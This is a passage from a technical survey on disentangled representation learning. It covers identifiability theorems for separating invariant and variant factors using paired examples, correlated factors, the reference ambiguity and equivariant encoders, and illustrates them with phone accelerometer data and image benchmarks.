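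To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues allowed the noise to be correlated across features, which restores the insensitivity to rotation. They measured disentanglement with a version of the mutual information gap, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when one feature holds much more information about a factor than any other feature does. On a dataset of simple shapes, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder.

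Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, then changed the data instead of the method. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, chosen so that an entangled code would have a lower training loss than a disentangled one. The patterns depended only on the existing factors, so the factors stayed the same. These are the average gaps over ten runs on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes.

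| Method | Original images | With the patterns | With random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Slow-VAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation contrastive learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Random noise did little harm here, so the β-VAE failed because of the specific structure of the patterns. On the dataset of simple shapes, though, noise alone also lowered its score, from 0.23 to 0.14. The Slow-VAE result is more troubling because its inventors had proved that the method, which also learns from how inputs change over time, can identify the factors under certain assumptions. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that in practice it still relied on the same accident as the β-VAE. A proof that the right solution is identifiable therefore doesn't establish that training finds it for the reason given in the proof. Permutation contrastive learning, which uses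 the order of the data in time but is not a VAE, was unaffected.

Whether real data have the convenient structure of these benchmarks is a question that Zietlow and colleagues leave open.

### Correlated factors

The benchmarks are also convenient because their factors vary independently. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of body height and foot length. A person can imagine either changing alone, but tall people usually have longer feet. A model with an independent feature for each would generate tall people with small feet too often.

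Träuble and colleagues prove that correlation between the true factors creates a bias against disentanglement. If the factors are correlated and the prior treats the features as independent, a model can match the data perfectly only if its features are entangled. Suppose that height $h$ and foot length $f$ are normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then $(h+f)/\sqrt{2}$ has variance 1.8, $(h-f)/\sqrt{2}$ has variance 0.2, and the two are independent. After rescaling, the features that fit the prior are therefore overall size and the difference between height and foot length. These entangled features fit better than separate features for height and foot length, whereas with independent factors entangled features could only fit equally well.

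The researchers trained 4,260 models, many of them on images in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. In one dataset, these were object size and viewing angle. Of the 180 models trained on the strongly correlated version of this dataset, even the one with the best DCI disentanglement score had two features that each mixed size and angle. One feature followed the line of the correlation and the other ran across it. The models could still handle combinations of factors that were missing from the training data, so entangled features do not prevent all generalisation. Training on pairs of images that share some factors, or using a few labels after training, helped to separate the mixed factors.

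In phone recordings, posture and orientation are correlated too, because sitting down changes both. A network trained to use independent features might encode a mixture of the two, and a person inspecting it could easily mistake the mixture for either one.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated factors cannot be encoded in independent groups of features, even when every factor is labeled. If one group captures height and another captures foot length, each group will contain some information about the other. Penalizing dependence between groups, as the covariance penalty of Cheung and colleagues does, therefore conflicts with encoding the factors accurately. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. Roughly, among people of the same height, the height features should contain no information about foot length. Models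 trained this way performed better when the correlation between the factors changed.

### Newer work: scores without known factors, and guidance by known ones

More recently, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) looked for a way around these limits in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, which proposes a score for data whose factors are unknown. They change one feature at a time and record in a matrix how much each number in the decoder's output varies. This score, a separation index, is high when different features affect different outputs, when the features together affect many outputs, and when several features are active. To account for differences between random seeds, they train each model several times (usually ten), match the features across runs and average the results.

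Lang and colleagues' own model scored 0.89 and 0.91 on the index for two artificial datasets, but only 0.08 for gene activity and 0.12 for photographs of faces. They attribute the lower values on real data to noise and overlapping structure, since one gene can take part in several biological processes. They report that the index agrees well with scores that use known factors. On the smaller artificial dataset, the agreement is weaker than this suggests, as a method called DIP-VAE-I came third of six on the index but last on the score of Higgins and colleagues.

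The index can also differ from disentanglement in principle, because it measures whether features affect separate outputs, whereas disentanglement requires them to encode separate factors. Turning a phone over changes almost all of the 600 numbers in a window, and so does switching from walking to jogging. Two features that encoded orientation and activity perfectly would therefore affect many of the same outputs and could get a low score. Lang and colleagues describe the index as a "non-causal proxy".

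*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) instead uses factors that scientists already know. Its method, Aux-VAE, ties one group of features to these factors, one feature per factor, and leaves a second group free to encode everything else. The loss penalises correlation between the known factors and the free group. On simulated images of galaxies with five known physical factors, Aux-VAE scored 0.88 on the paper's measure of disentanglement, compared with 0.48 for a β-VAE. That measure is based on correlations between features and known factors, which the training loss also targets, so a high score partly confirms that training met its objective. Aux-VAE also scored higher on an older measure that the loss doesn't target directly, by 0.81 to 0.39.

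The researchers then withheld some of the factors from training. Adding noise to the free group made no difference to the reconstructed images when training used all five factors, but it damaged them considerably when training used only brightness and blur, because the free group then had to encode the galaxy's size and distortion. When the researchers instead left out brightness and blur, the free features encoded brightness jointly. The method thus gives clear labels to factors that somebody has already named and measured, while the rest stay entangled. Ganguli and colleagues plan to test the method on real data next.

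## When paired examples identify the invariant group

Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to methods that learn from individual inputs. The two inputs in a positive pair share some factors, and a training method can use this extra information even if nobody has named or measured those factors. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, this is enough to separate the shared factors from the rest. Their theorems are the best support for the second premise, because they show that if the assumptions hold, a network that meets its objective has an invariant group that matches a real group of factors.

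### The guarantee

The theorems start from an account of where pairs come from. A function $f$ turns the invariant factors $c$ and the variant factors $s$ into an input. The other member of the pair has the same $c$ but new values for some or all of the variant factors:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s}).$$

For phone data, $f$ stands for the physics that turns a person's movements and a phone's orientation into 600 readings. The encoder receives only $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, not the factors.

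A learned group $\hat{c}$ *block-identifies* the invariant factors $c$ if $\hat{c} = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The group then depends only on the invariant factors, and it keeps all the information about them because $h$ can be undone. Suppose $c$ consists of the speed and height of a person's steps. Two features that encode speed plus height and speed minus height meet the condition, because both factors can be recovered from them. Speed alone doesn't, because it leaves out height. Adding even a little of the phone's tilt to either feature would also break the condition, because tilt isn't part of $c$.

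Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the guarantee for three training methods. One fits a model that generates pairs, and another uses an encoder that is invertible by construction. The third comes closest to common practice. It allows an ordinary encoder $g$, whose features lie between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term, alignment, is the average squared distance between the features of two paired inputs. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the features of different inputs spread over their range. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread and negative otherwise. A single feature that spreads evenly over only half of its range has an entropy of $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, which adds 0.69 to the loss. Features with the same value for every input would align perfectly, but their entropy would be infinitely negative. The loss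 reaches its minimum of 0 only when the features match exactly within each pair and spread perfectly evenly across inputs.

A standard contrastive loss approximates this objective when it uses many negatives, because pushing different inputs apart spreads their features out. But the ratio that Shen and colleagues minimise reaches its minimum of zero when the invariant features in each pair point in the same direction, even if they reveal little about the window. An invariant group that recorded only how vigorously a person moved could achieve this. Their loss therefore encourages the group to hold only invariant information, though it can reach its minimum without the group holding all of that information.

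### Why exact agreement excludes the variant factors

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the members of each pair agree exactly on the invariant features, yet one of these features still depends on the phone's tilt somewhere. For example, it might rise for a certain movement as the tilt goes from 40 to 42 degrees. All the functions are smooth, so the feature must also rise for slightly different movements. By assumption, small changes of tilt occur in the pairs with positive probability. Some pairs will therefore have one member near 40.5 degrees and the other near 41.5, and the feature will differ between them. This contradicts exact agreement, so the feature can't depend on tilt anywhere. The same argument excludes every other factor that sometimes changes within a pair.

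The entropy term ensures that the features keep all the information in $c$. Replacing each invariant factor with its percentile, given the values of the factors before it, gives features that agree within pairs and spread out evenly, so a loss of 0 is attainable. Any encoder that attains it must fill the whole range of its features using $c$ alone, and an earlier theorem implies that such a function of $c$ is invertible.

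The theorems allow the factors to be correlated, including in the way that biases a β-VAE towards entangled features, provided that every combination of factor values can occur. The invariant factors may even cause the variant ones, as when sitting down tilts the phone. In that case, even a correctly identified invariant group helps to predict the variant factors.

### When the assumptions fail

The two examples in each pair have to share the invariant factors exactly. Suppose a developer pairs windows recorded a minute apart, assuming that people keep doing the same thing, but some of them stop walking in between. Requiring the features to agree exactly would then remove the distinction between walking and standing, by the same argument that removes the tilt. In practice, training would probably make the features agree only approximately, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

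Conversely, a factor that never changes within a pair counts as invariant, even if the developer considers it variant. Each variant factor has to change in some pairs, though they needn't all change at once. If the developer rotates windows about only one of the phone's axes, part of the orientation stays in the invariant group.

The function $f$ has to be invertible, so that each input has only one explanation in terms of the factors. This assumption can fail when a person is motionless, because the phone then measures little besides gravity and its readings depend almost entirely on its orientation relative to the vertical. If phones can lie at any angle, a standing person whose phone lies flat produces the same readings as a seated person whose phone lies along the thigh. No encoder can work out the posture from such a window, however good the pairs are.

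The theorems also assume that the developer knows how many invariant factors there are. In a simulation with five invariant and five variant factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried groups of different sizes. Groups that were too small encoded a mixture of the invariant factors and lost some of the information. Groups that were too large also encoded some variant information, because of the entropy term in the objective. If two features depend on a single factor, their values lie along a curve, and a distribution on a curve has infinitely negative entropy. The objective therefore scores better when the spare dimension encodes variant information, even though the features then differ somewhat within pairs.

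The true number of invariant factors could be very large for rotated phone windows. A rotation has three degrees of freedom, so up to 597 of the 600 dimensions in which windows can vary are invariant. They include the wearer's gait, the exact timing of each step and even the sensor noise, which turns along with the signal when a computer rotates the window. A group of 32 features can hold only a small part of this information. The contrastive loss does not favor the part about the activity, so in Shen and colleagues' network the task loss has to do so.

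Finally, the theorems apply to continuous factors, given unlimited data and the best possible solution to the training problem. Activity is a category, so strictly speaking the theorems don't cover the phone example.

### Which factors survive common image augmentations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-generated images, to compare ordinary augmentations with the pairs in the theorems. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a cow, under a coloured spotlight and above a coloured ground. The object's class and ten continuous factors determine the image. Some factors depend on others; hares, for instance, tend to match the colours of their surroundings.

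The researchers made pairs either by applying an ordinary augmentation to the finished image or by changing selected factors of the scene and keeping the others fixed. After contrastive training with eight features, they tried to predict every factor from the features. In the table, the score for class is accuracy (guessing would give 0.14), and the other scores are $R^2$. All scores are averages over three runs.

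| Source of the pairs | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion of the image | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| New hues in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Small crops of the image | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| New positions in the scene | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
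| Rotation of the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| New rotations in the scene | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

None of these changes alters the object's class, so by the theorem the class should always end up in the invariant group. It did whenever the researchers changed the scene. But with colour distortion alone, the accuracy was 0.42, and with small crops alone it was no better than guessing. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that augmentations create images that the scene's own factors could not. For example, colour distortion produces rich combinations of colours, while each hue in the scene has only one degree of freedom. The altered images can therefore share properties that the original factors don't describe, and the encoder may use these as shortcuts instead of the class.

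The small crops are the clearest case, because the features encoded the background hue perfectly and none of the other listed factors. Two crops of one picture have the same background, which is enough to match them. Adding colour distortion removes this shortcut, and the class can then be fully recovered from the features. Augmentations can also have effects beyond the one they are named for. For example, rotating an image changes the object's position in the picture as well as its orientation.

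The table also has a less obvious problem. Rotation scored 0.30 when only the hues changed, which made rotation invariant, and 0.28 when rotation itself changed. The object's class accounts for these scores, because each class has its own typical orientation. With the distributions the researchers used, class alone explains about 28% of the variance in each rotation angle, so in both cases the features may have held almost no information about rotation beyond the class. Similarly, the spotlight's hue scored 0.00 when only positions changed, although it was invariant in those pairs.

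Even with pairs made in the scene itself, the invariant group left out much of what stayed the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that training uses limited data and a limited number of negatives. An encoder that can already tell each image from its negatives by class and position gains little from also encoding rotation.

### Prediction first, then pairs

Hua and colleagues have a theorem that covers both the invariant and variant groups. Their method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by making the features of related observations predictable from one another and needs no decoder. Their SplitJEPA experiment showed that shuffling the pairs ruins the split without reducing the total information.

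The paper begins with an example in which reconstruction fails to identify the invariant factor. An encoder has one invariant factor $a$ and one variant factor $b$, but it outputs $a + b^2$ in place of $a$. If the decoder subtracts $b^2$ before it produces the observation, every observation stays the same. But the states $(a,b) = (2,1)$ and $(2,2)$, which share their invariant factor, become $(3,1)$ and $(6,2)$. Reconstruction error can't reveal the problem because no information is missing, but a positive pair can, because it shows that 3 and 6 should have been equal.

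SplitJEPA uses two kinds of pairs. In predictive pairs, all the factors drift a little, as they would between successive moments:

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $z$ contains all the factors, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The term $\epsilon$ is independent noise with the same distribution, and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Training makes the features of $z$ and $z'$ as similar as possible while requiring each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others.

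This favours features that are linear in the factors, because nonlinear ones are harder to predict. With $\rho = 0.5$, the value in Hua and colleagues' simulation, $a$ has a correlation of 0.5 between the two moments, while $b^2$ has a correlation of only $\rho^2 = 0.25$. The average squared distance between features with variance 1 is twice the difference between 1 and their correlation. It is therefore 1.0 for $a$ and 1.33 for the mixture $a + b^2$, after rescaling. By the theorem, the best encoder is a rotation of the true factors, possibly with a reflection:

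$$r_H = A_{11} z_H + A_{12} z_L, \qquad r_L = A_{21} z_H + A_{22} z_L.$$

The subscript $H$ marks the invariant group and $L$ the variant group. The four matrices $A$ are the blocks of the rotation. Prediction alone can't determine the rotation, which may still mix the groups through $A_{12}$ and $A_{21}$.

The other kind of pair shares $z_H$ exactly. The invariant features of its two members differ by $A_{12}\,\Delta z_L$, where $\Delta z_L$ is the change in the variant factors. If this difference is zero for every pair, and the changes span every direction, then $A_{12}$ must be zero. Because the four blocks form a rotation, $A_{21}$ must also be zero, so the variant group contains no invariant factors.

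Hua and colleagues call it *sufficient variation* when the pairs together cover every direction. One pair can change the camera's viewpoint and another the lighting, so no single pair has to vary everything. But if viewpoint and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two stays constant in every pair, and no method can distinguish it from an invariant factor from those pairs alone.

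In practice agreement is never exact, so Hua and colleagues also derive a bound on the mixing:

$$\lVert A_{12} \rVert_F \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}.$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A_{12}$. On the right, $\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between the invariant features in a pair, and $\mu$ is the average squared change in whichever variant direction changes least. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the average squared change is 1 in every variant direction, the mixing is at most 0.1. If the average squared change is only 0.01 in one direction, the bound rises to 1, which for one factor in each group allows the two features to be swapped completely. A low loss is therefore evidence of a clean split only if the pairs varied enough in every variant direction. The bound also assumes that prediction has already recovered the factors up to a rotation.

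### Results from a simulation and from robots

In the simulation, Hua and colleagues used four invariant and four variant factors. They trained an encoder by prediction, froze it, and looked for the four directions in which matched inputs differed least. All the methods they compared used this encoder, so they had the same total $R^2$, about 0.998. The mixing $\lVert A_{12} \rVert_F$ averaged 0.33 over five runs without pair information and 0.003 with it. The mixing in the other direction fell from 0.33 to 0.024.

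Without pairs, the mixing was 0.33, compared with about 1.4 for a random rotation of eight features, so the encoder must already have been fairly close to the right split. A further test removed this advantage by blending the two groups thoroughly before a nonlinear step. The mixing was then 1.09 without pair information and 0.006 with it, at a total $R^2$ of about 0.977, which is more convincing evidence that the pairs produced the split.

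The result depends on the prediction stage. When the researchers made the simulated observations more nonlinear, the total $R^2$ fell from 0.998 to 0.877 in a single run, and their measure of mixing rose from 0.003 to 0.139.

They also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a goal or picks it up. Some pairs showed the same moment from two cameras. Others came from different attempts at the same task and matched only approximately. In the picking task, changing the camera moved the invariant features by 0.18 times the distance between random images, and the variant features by 1.51 times. The comparison with random images shows that training largely met its objective for changes of camera. Shen and colleagues' results lack this kind of baseline.

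Hua and colleagues then trained controllers that received either the invariant group alone or both groups. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the cube came within 10 cm of the goal.

| Condition | Pushing, invariant group | Pushing, both groups | Picking, invariant group | Picking, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.3 | 99.3 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| Camera turned by 10° | 71.5 | 75.3 | 30.3 | 27.7 |
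| Lighting at 60% | 99.7 | 98.3 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| New camera angle and lighting | 64.5 | 70.2 | 28.3 | 30.3 |

Leaving out the variant group made little difference. With three runs and standard deviations of up to 13 points, neither version is clearly better. The invariant group evidently holds most of what the controller needs, but the variant group could also hold a copy of that information without affecting these scores. There is stronger evidence that agreement within pairs is useful. Removing the invariance loss reduced success at pushing under a new camera angle and lighting from 64.5% to 15.7% when the controller used the invariant group alone.

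Pairs from different attempts add variation but match less exactly on the invariant factors. Leaving them out did no harm, or even helped, in several of the pushing tests, but it hurt performance at picking under a new camera angle. The theorem assumes that pairs are both exact and varied, but a developer may have to give up some of one quality to get more of the other.

The theorem also assumes that all the factors are independent normal variables, while von Kügelgen and colleagues allow almost any dependence. SplitJEPA's features have to be uncorrelated, so they can't be the correct ones when an invariant factor is correlated with a variant one. The stronger assumption lets Hua and colleagues identify the variant group as well, and both groups up to a rotation instead of an arbitrary invertible re-encoding. The position of a robot's arm is unlikely to be independent of the position of the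 cube it is pushing, so the robot results show that the method is useful beyond its assumptions but don't confirm the theorem.

### Weaker evidence than pairs

Invariance can also refer to predictions instead of features, and then it identifies much less. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, study a network that predicts a target in several environments, each created by intervening on the hidden causes. The network has no paired examples, and the goal is to recover each cause separately, which is harder than recovering a group. They prove that even a predictor that works under every possible intervention leaves the features undetermined, because the encoder can scramble the causes in any invertible way if the later layers undo the scrambling. Even if the later layers must be linear, when the target depends on only one of two causes, the feature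 for the other can still take almost any form.

This is consistent with the theorems about pairs, which constrain the features directly. Like Kvinge and colleagues' proof about invariant outputs, it shows that stable answers reveal little about the features. Bing and colleagues point out that the lack of identifiability isn't a problem for making good predictions in new environments. It matters when someone wants to interpret the features.

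Other researchers replace pairs with *domains*, collections of inputs whose style differs from one collection to another, such as photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The method requires the invariant features to have the same overall distribution in every domain, so nobody has to find a cat and a dog in the same pose. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, prove that this can identify both groups even when their sizes are unknown, if the two groups of factors are independent and the styles differ enough between domains.

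Oversized groups allow a degenerate solution in which the invariant group is constant, and so has the same distribution everywhere, while the variant group encodes everything. Shrestha and Fu prevent this by penalising the number of variant features in use. In their experiments with 384 invariant and 128 variant features, changing the invariant features' values barely changed the pose of the generated cats without the penalty, but clearly changed it with the penalty.

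Shrestha and Fu also remark that the 2021 proof essentially works without knowing the exact size of the invariant group, as long as the goal is to learn only that group. This is true of the argument from exact agreement, but the 2021 simulation shows that an objective with an entropy term can still fill spare features with variant information.

It is often unrealistic to assume the groups are independent, since lighting effects, for example, depend on an object's shape. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that small changes in the invariant factors and small changes in the variant factors move the input in perpendicular directions. If this condition holds only approximately, the paper's theorem still guarantees that the invariant group is identified, but the variant group may contain traces of the invariant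 factors.

Phone accelerometer data illustrate both possibilities. Turning the phone slightly changes each reading in a direction perpendicular to the reading, and walking more vigorously scales up the part that comes from movement. These two changes are perpendicular over a window in which the movement's acceleration averages zero. Sitting down fails the test because it changes the direction of gravity relative to the phone, as turning the phone does.

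### The pairs define what "invariant" means

Because the invariant factors are whatever the members of a pair share, the same recordings, encoder and loss can produce quite different invariant groups:

| Pair | What the invariant group should encode |
|---|---|
| A window and a rotated copy | Everything except the orientation, including the activity and the wearer |
| Two people doing the same activity | The activity |
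| One person doing two different activities | The wearer, along with habits such as where they carry the phone |

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) classifies earlier identifiability results by the source of their invariance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that choosing an augmentation implicitly decides which features count as invariant, and they urge particular care in medical imaging. If colour helps to distinguish a harmless mole from a dangerous one, training on colour-distorted copies will remove that diagnostic sign from the invariant group. Hua and colleagues make a similar point about viewpoint, which is irrelevant for recognising an object but essential for working out where the camera is.

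Some developers choose pairs using the same information they want the invariant group to capture. *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2021 theorem to networks that classify linked items, such as Wikipedia articles. It pairs items with the same class label and assumes that they share their invariant factors exactly. Under this assumption, the factors can't vary within a class, which conflicts with the theorem's assumption that they vary continuously. The invariant group also can't contain anything beyond the labels used to make the pairs.

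## Why the variant group is harder to pin down

The invariant group's features should match across a positive pair, which gives training a definite target. The variant group has no such target, because the pair shows that the variant factors changed but not what their values were before or after. The pairs also never match a walking window with a jogging window in the same orientation, so they don't push the network to represent a 30-degree tilt the same way for both activities. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove block-identifiability only for the invariant group.

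### What pairs leave undetermined

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divide disentanglement into two properties and work out which of these properties training on pairs can guarantee. They define both for a generator, a network that turns features into inputs. A group of features is *consistent* with its factors if holding the group fixed keeps those factors fixed, even when other features change. It is *restricted* to its factors if changing only the group changes only those factors.

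Shu and colleagues prove that if a generator reproduces the distribution of pairs that share their invariant factors, its invariant group is consistent, so changing only the variant features never changes the activity. But the invariant group need not be restricted, so changing only the invariant features, say from walking to jogging, might also turn the phone over.

Their counterexample has one invariant factor, an angle that is equally likely to take any value, and two variant factors, the coordinates of a random point in a disc. The faulty generator rotates the point by the invariant angle. Rotating a disc leaves it unchanged, so the generated pairs have exactly the right distribution. But the same variant features, (0.5, 0), stand for the point (0.5, 0) when the invariant angle is 0° and for (0, 0.5) when it is 90°.

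Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, using supervision that targeted only one of the two properties for a single factor. Models that scored high on one property usually scored high on the other, although neither implies the other. The researchers attribute this pattern to inductive bias but don't explain why it occurs. They suspect the pattern has led others to think that shared factors are enough to guarantee disentanglement.

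Adding pairs that share the variant factors but differ in the invariant ones would provide the missing guarantee. For phone data, each pair would be two windows recorded during different activities with the phone at the same angle. Rotating existing recordings can't produce these pairs, because nobody noted each phone's original angle in the pocket.

### Three requirements for a variant group

Developers can ask more or less of the variant group.

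| What the variant group has to do | What training checks | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Help with reconstruction | The decoder can rebuild the input from both groups | Which inputs form pairs |
| Differ between the two inputs | The variant features in a pair are far apart | Which inputs form pairs |
| Change predictably (equivariance) | Transforming the input changes the features by a set rule | Which inputs form pairs, and the transformation between them |

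A leftover group that is trained only to help with reconstruction must at least retain the input's orientation. Requiring the features to differ when the input is rotated doesn't ensure this. A feature that indicates only whether the input was rotated, without recording its orientation, would satisfy the variant term of Structured Contrastive Learning.

### The reference ambiguity

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, study a leftover group in detail. Their main example uses pairs of images that show the same car from two viewpoints, without a record of either viewpoint. The encoder computes variant features $N_v$ and invariant features $N_c$, and training minimises

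$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|x_1 - \mathrm{Dec}(N_v(x_1), N_c(x_2))\big|^2 + \big|x_2 - \mathrm{Dec}(N_v(x_2), N_c(x_1))\big|^2\Big].$$

The decoder therefore has to rebuild each image from its own variant features and its partner's invariant features. The researchers also trained a version with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real pairs from pairs in which the decoder generated one image. The decoder generates that image from the invariant features of one car and the variant features of another.

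Szabó and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, this information identifies the invariant group but not the variant group. The meaning of a variant code can depend on the invariant factors, a problem they call the *reference ambiguity*. In the proof, two viewpoints are equally likely, and the encoder swaps their codes for half of the cars. The decoder gets the car type from the invariant group, so it can undo the swap for those cars and rebuild every image perfectly. The swap also leaves the distribution of the codes unchanged.

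Their example has two equally common car types, $c = 0$ and $c = 1$, and a viewpoint $v$ that can be any angle from −180° to 180° with equal probability. The encoder outputs

$$T(v, c) = v(2c - 1),$$

which is $v$ for type 1 and $-v$ for type 0. A code of 30 therefore means 30° for one car and −30° for the other.

All the training constraints still hold. The invariant features in each pair match as before. Exchanging them within a pair causes no error, because both images show the same car, so they follow the same convention. If the variant features of a type 0 car at 30° are combined with the invariant features of a type 1 car, the decoder produces a type 1 car at −30°, which is the wrong viewpoint. But the image is realistic and shows the right car, and real pairs also show the car from a random second viewpoint, so the discriminator cannot distinguish it from a real image.

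The variant features don't leak the car type, because both types are equally likely given a code of 30. On their own, they give only the viewpoint's distance from zero, because 30° and −30° are equally likely too. A variant group can therefore hold none of the other group's information and still fail to match a real factor. Mathieu and colleagues tried to predict the identity of animated characters from their leftover group, and the error rate was 59.8%, against 60.7% for guessing. That is good evidence against leakage, but a mirrored code would pass the same test.

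Assuming that the two groups of factors are independent does not solve the problem by itself. In Szabó and colleagues' example, the viewpoint and the mirrored code are both independent of the car type, so assuming independence does not rule out the mirrored code. Still, according to *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023), earlier theorems that recover both groups rely on independence, while those that allow dependence recover only the invariant group.

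Shrestha and Fu call independence the key to identifying the style, but they combine it with differences between domains. Suppose a second collection shows all cars from angles between 0° and 90°. The mirrored codes there would lie between 0 and 90 for type 1 and between −90 and 0 for type 0, so they would depend on the car type, which the independence requirement forbids. Hua and colleagues recover both groups by making the features linear in the factors, which excludes a product such as $v(2c-1)$.

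In the experiments, the ambiguity appeared only on the hardest data. Szabó and colleagues rendered about 3,300 car models from 24 viewpoints, 15° apart. When the background was white, the viewpoint always transferred correctly from one car to another, and they saw no ambiguity with handwritten digits either. When they put random photographs behind the cars, most transfers were still correct, but some had the wrong viewpoint. They suggest this may be because these images are more complex. Success on simple images is therefore weak evidence that a variant code will have one meaning throughout a more realistic dataset.

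### The shortcut problem

A leftover group can also fail in the cruder way that Mathieu and colleagues warned about, with the decoder ignoring the invariant group. This can happen when the variant group is large enough to describe the entire input. Combining the variant features of $x_3$ with the invariant features of $x_1$ then simply gives $x_3$ again:

$$\mathrm{Dec}(N_v(x_3), N_c(x_1)) = x_3.$$

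Szabó and colleagues call this the *shortcut problem*. The reconstruction loss doesn't penalize it, because the decoder always has access to each image's own variant features.

The experiments on cars with a white background used variant groups of 2, 16 and 128 features, each alongside 1,024 invariant features. Two features are enough to encode a viewpoint on a circle, for example as the cosine and sine of its angle. With the reconstruction loss alone, transfers from one car to another got worse as the variant group grew, and at 128 features the group no longer separated the viewpoints well. With the discriminator, transfers were equally good at every size.

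The discriminator helps because both images in a real pair always show the same car. If the decoder ignored the invariant features of $x_1$, it would produce the car in $x_3$ and the mismatch would be obvious. Developers can also avoid the shortcut by making the variant group small, but they have to find the right size by trial and error. Neither remedy removes the reference ambiguity, since a mirrored code needs no extra features and produces realistic pairs. The discriminator also doesn't prevent the variant group from keeping a copy of the car type that the decoder doesn't use.

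### What equivariance adds

Equivariance gives the variant group a more definite target. If $g$ is a transformation, such as a turn by 10 degrees, an equivariant encoder $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\varphi(g \cdot x) = g \cdot \varphi(x).$$

In words, transforming the input and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the features. In *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022) train an encoder with two outputs, a class that should stay the same when the input is transformed and a pose that should change with it. Each training example contains an input, its transformed copy and the transformation between them. Szabó and colleagues' method doesn't need the transformation, but for rotated phone windows it is known anyway.

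This rules out the mirrored code. Turning a car by 10° has to raise its pose code by 10 whatever the car, whereas a mirrored code would fall by 10 for one of the types. But Marchetti and colleagues also prove that some freedom remains. For rotations about one axis, the pose code can be

$$v + h_c,$$

where the offset $h_c$ depends on the object. Each car can thus have its own zero, and a code of 30 might mean 30° for one car and 10° for another. Differences between codes for the same object have a definite meaning, but comparisons between objects don't.

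Marchetti and colleagues describe their representations as guaranteed to be lossless, interpretable and disentangled, but interpreting a single pose code still requires knowing which pose counts as zero for that object. This is a serious limitation for phone data, because no rotation turns one recorded window into another, so each window counts as a separate object. The theorem therefore allows a different zero for every window, although a network that encodes similar windows similarly would probably give them similar zeros. The theorem also assumes that every transformation other than the identity changes every input. This is false for a phone at rest, because turning it about the vertical axis doesn't change its gravity readings.

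The pose output is also restricted to elements of the set of transformations, such as an angle, so it can't describe the whole input. Equivariance alone doesn't impose this limit. The raw accelerometer readings, for example, are equivariant under rotation, and they contain all the information in the window.

### Learning which features should change

*Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (Swarnali, Zhang and Hossain, 2025) combines equivariance with a learned split between the two groups. Each feature has a trainable score. Features that score above a threshold form the variant group, and the rest form the invariant group. A hard threshold has no usable gradient for training, so the researchers use a standard approximation that passes the gradient through as if the threshold were absent.

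The title refers to a *group action*, a rule for applying transformations under which two turns in succession have the same effect as their combination. (A "group" here is a mathematical set of transformations, not a group of features.) For an image $x$ and its rotated copy $T_g(x)$, training minimises

$$\big\lVert D([\Phi_g(z_v); z_i]) - T_g(x) \big\rVert^2 + \lVert z_i - z_i' \rVert^2 + \lVert \Phi_g(z_v) - z_v' \rVert^2.$$

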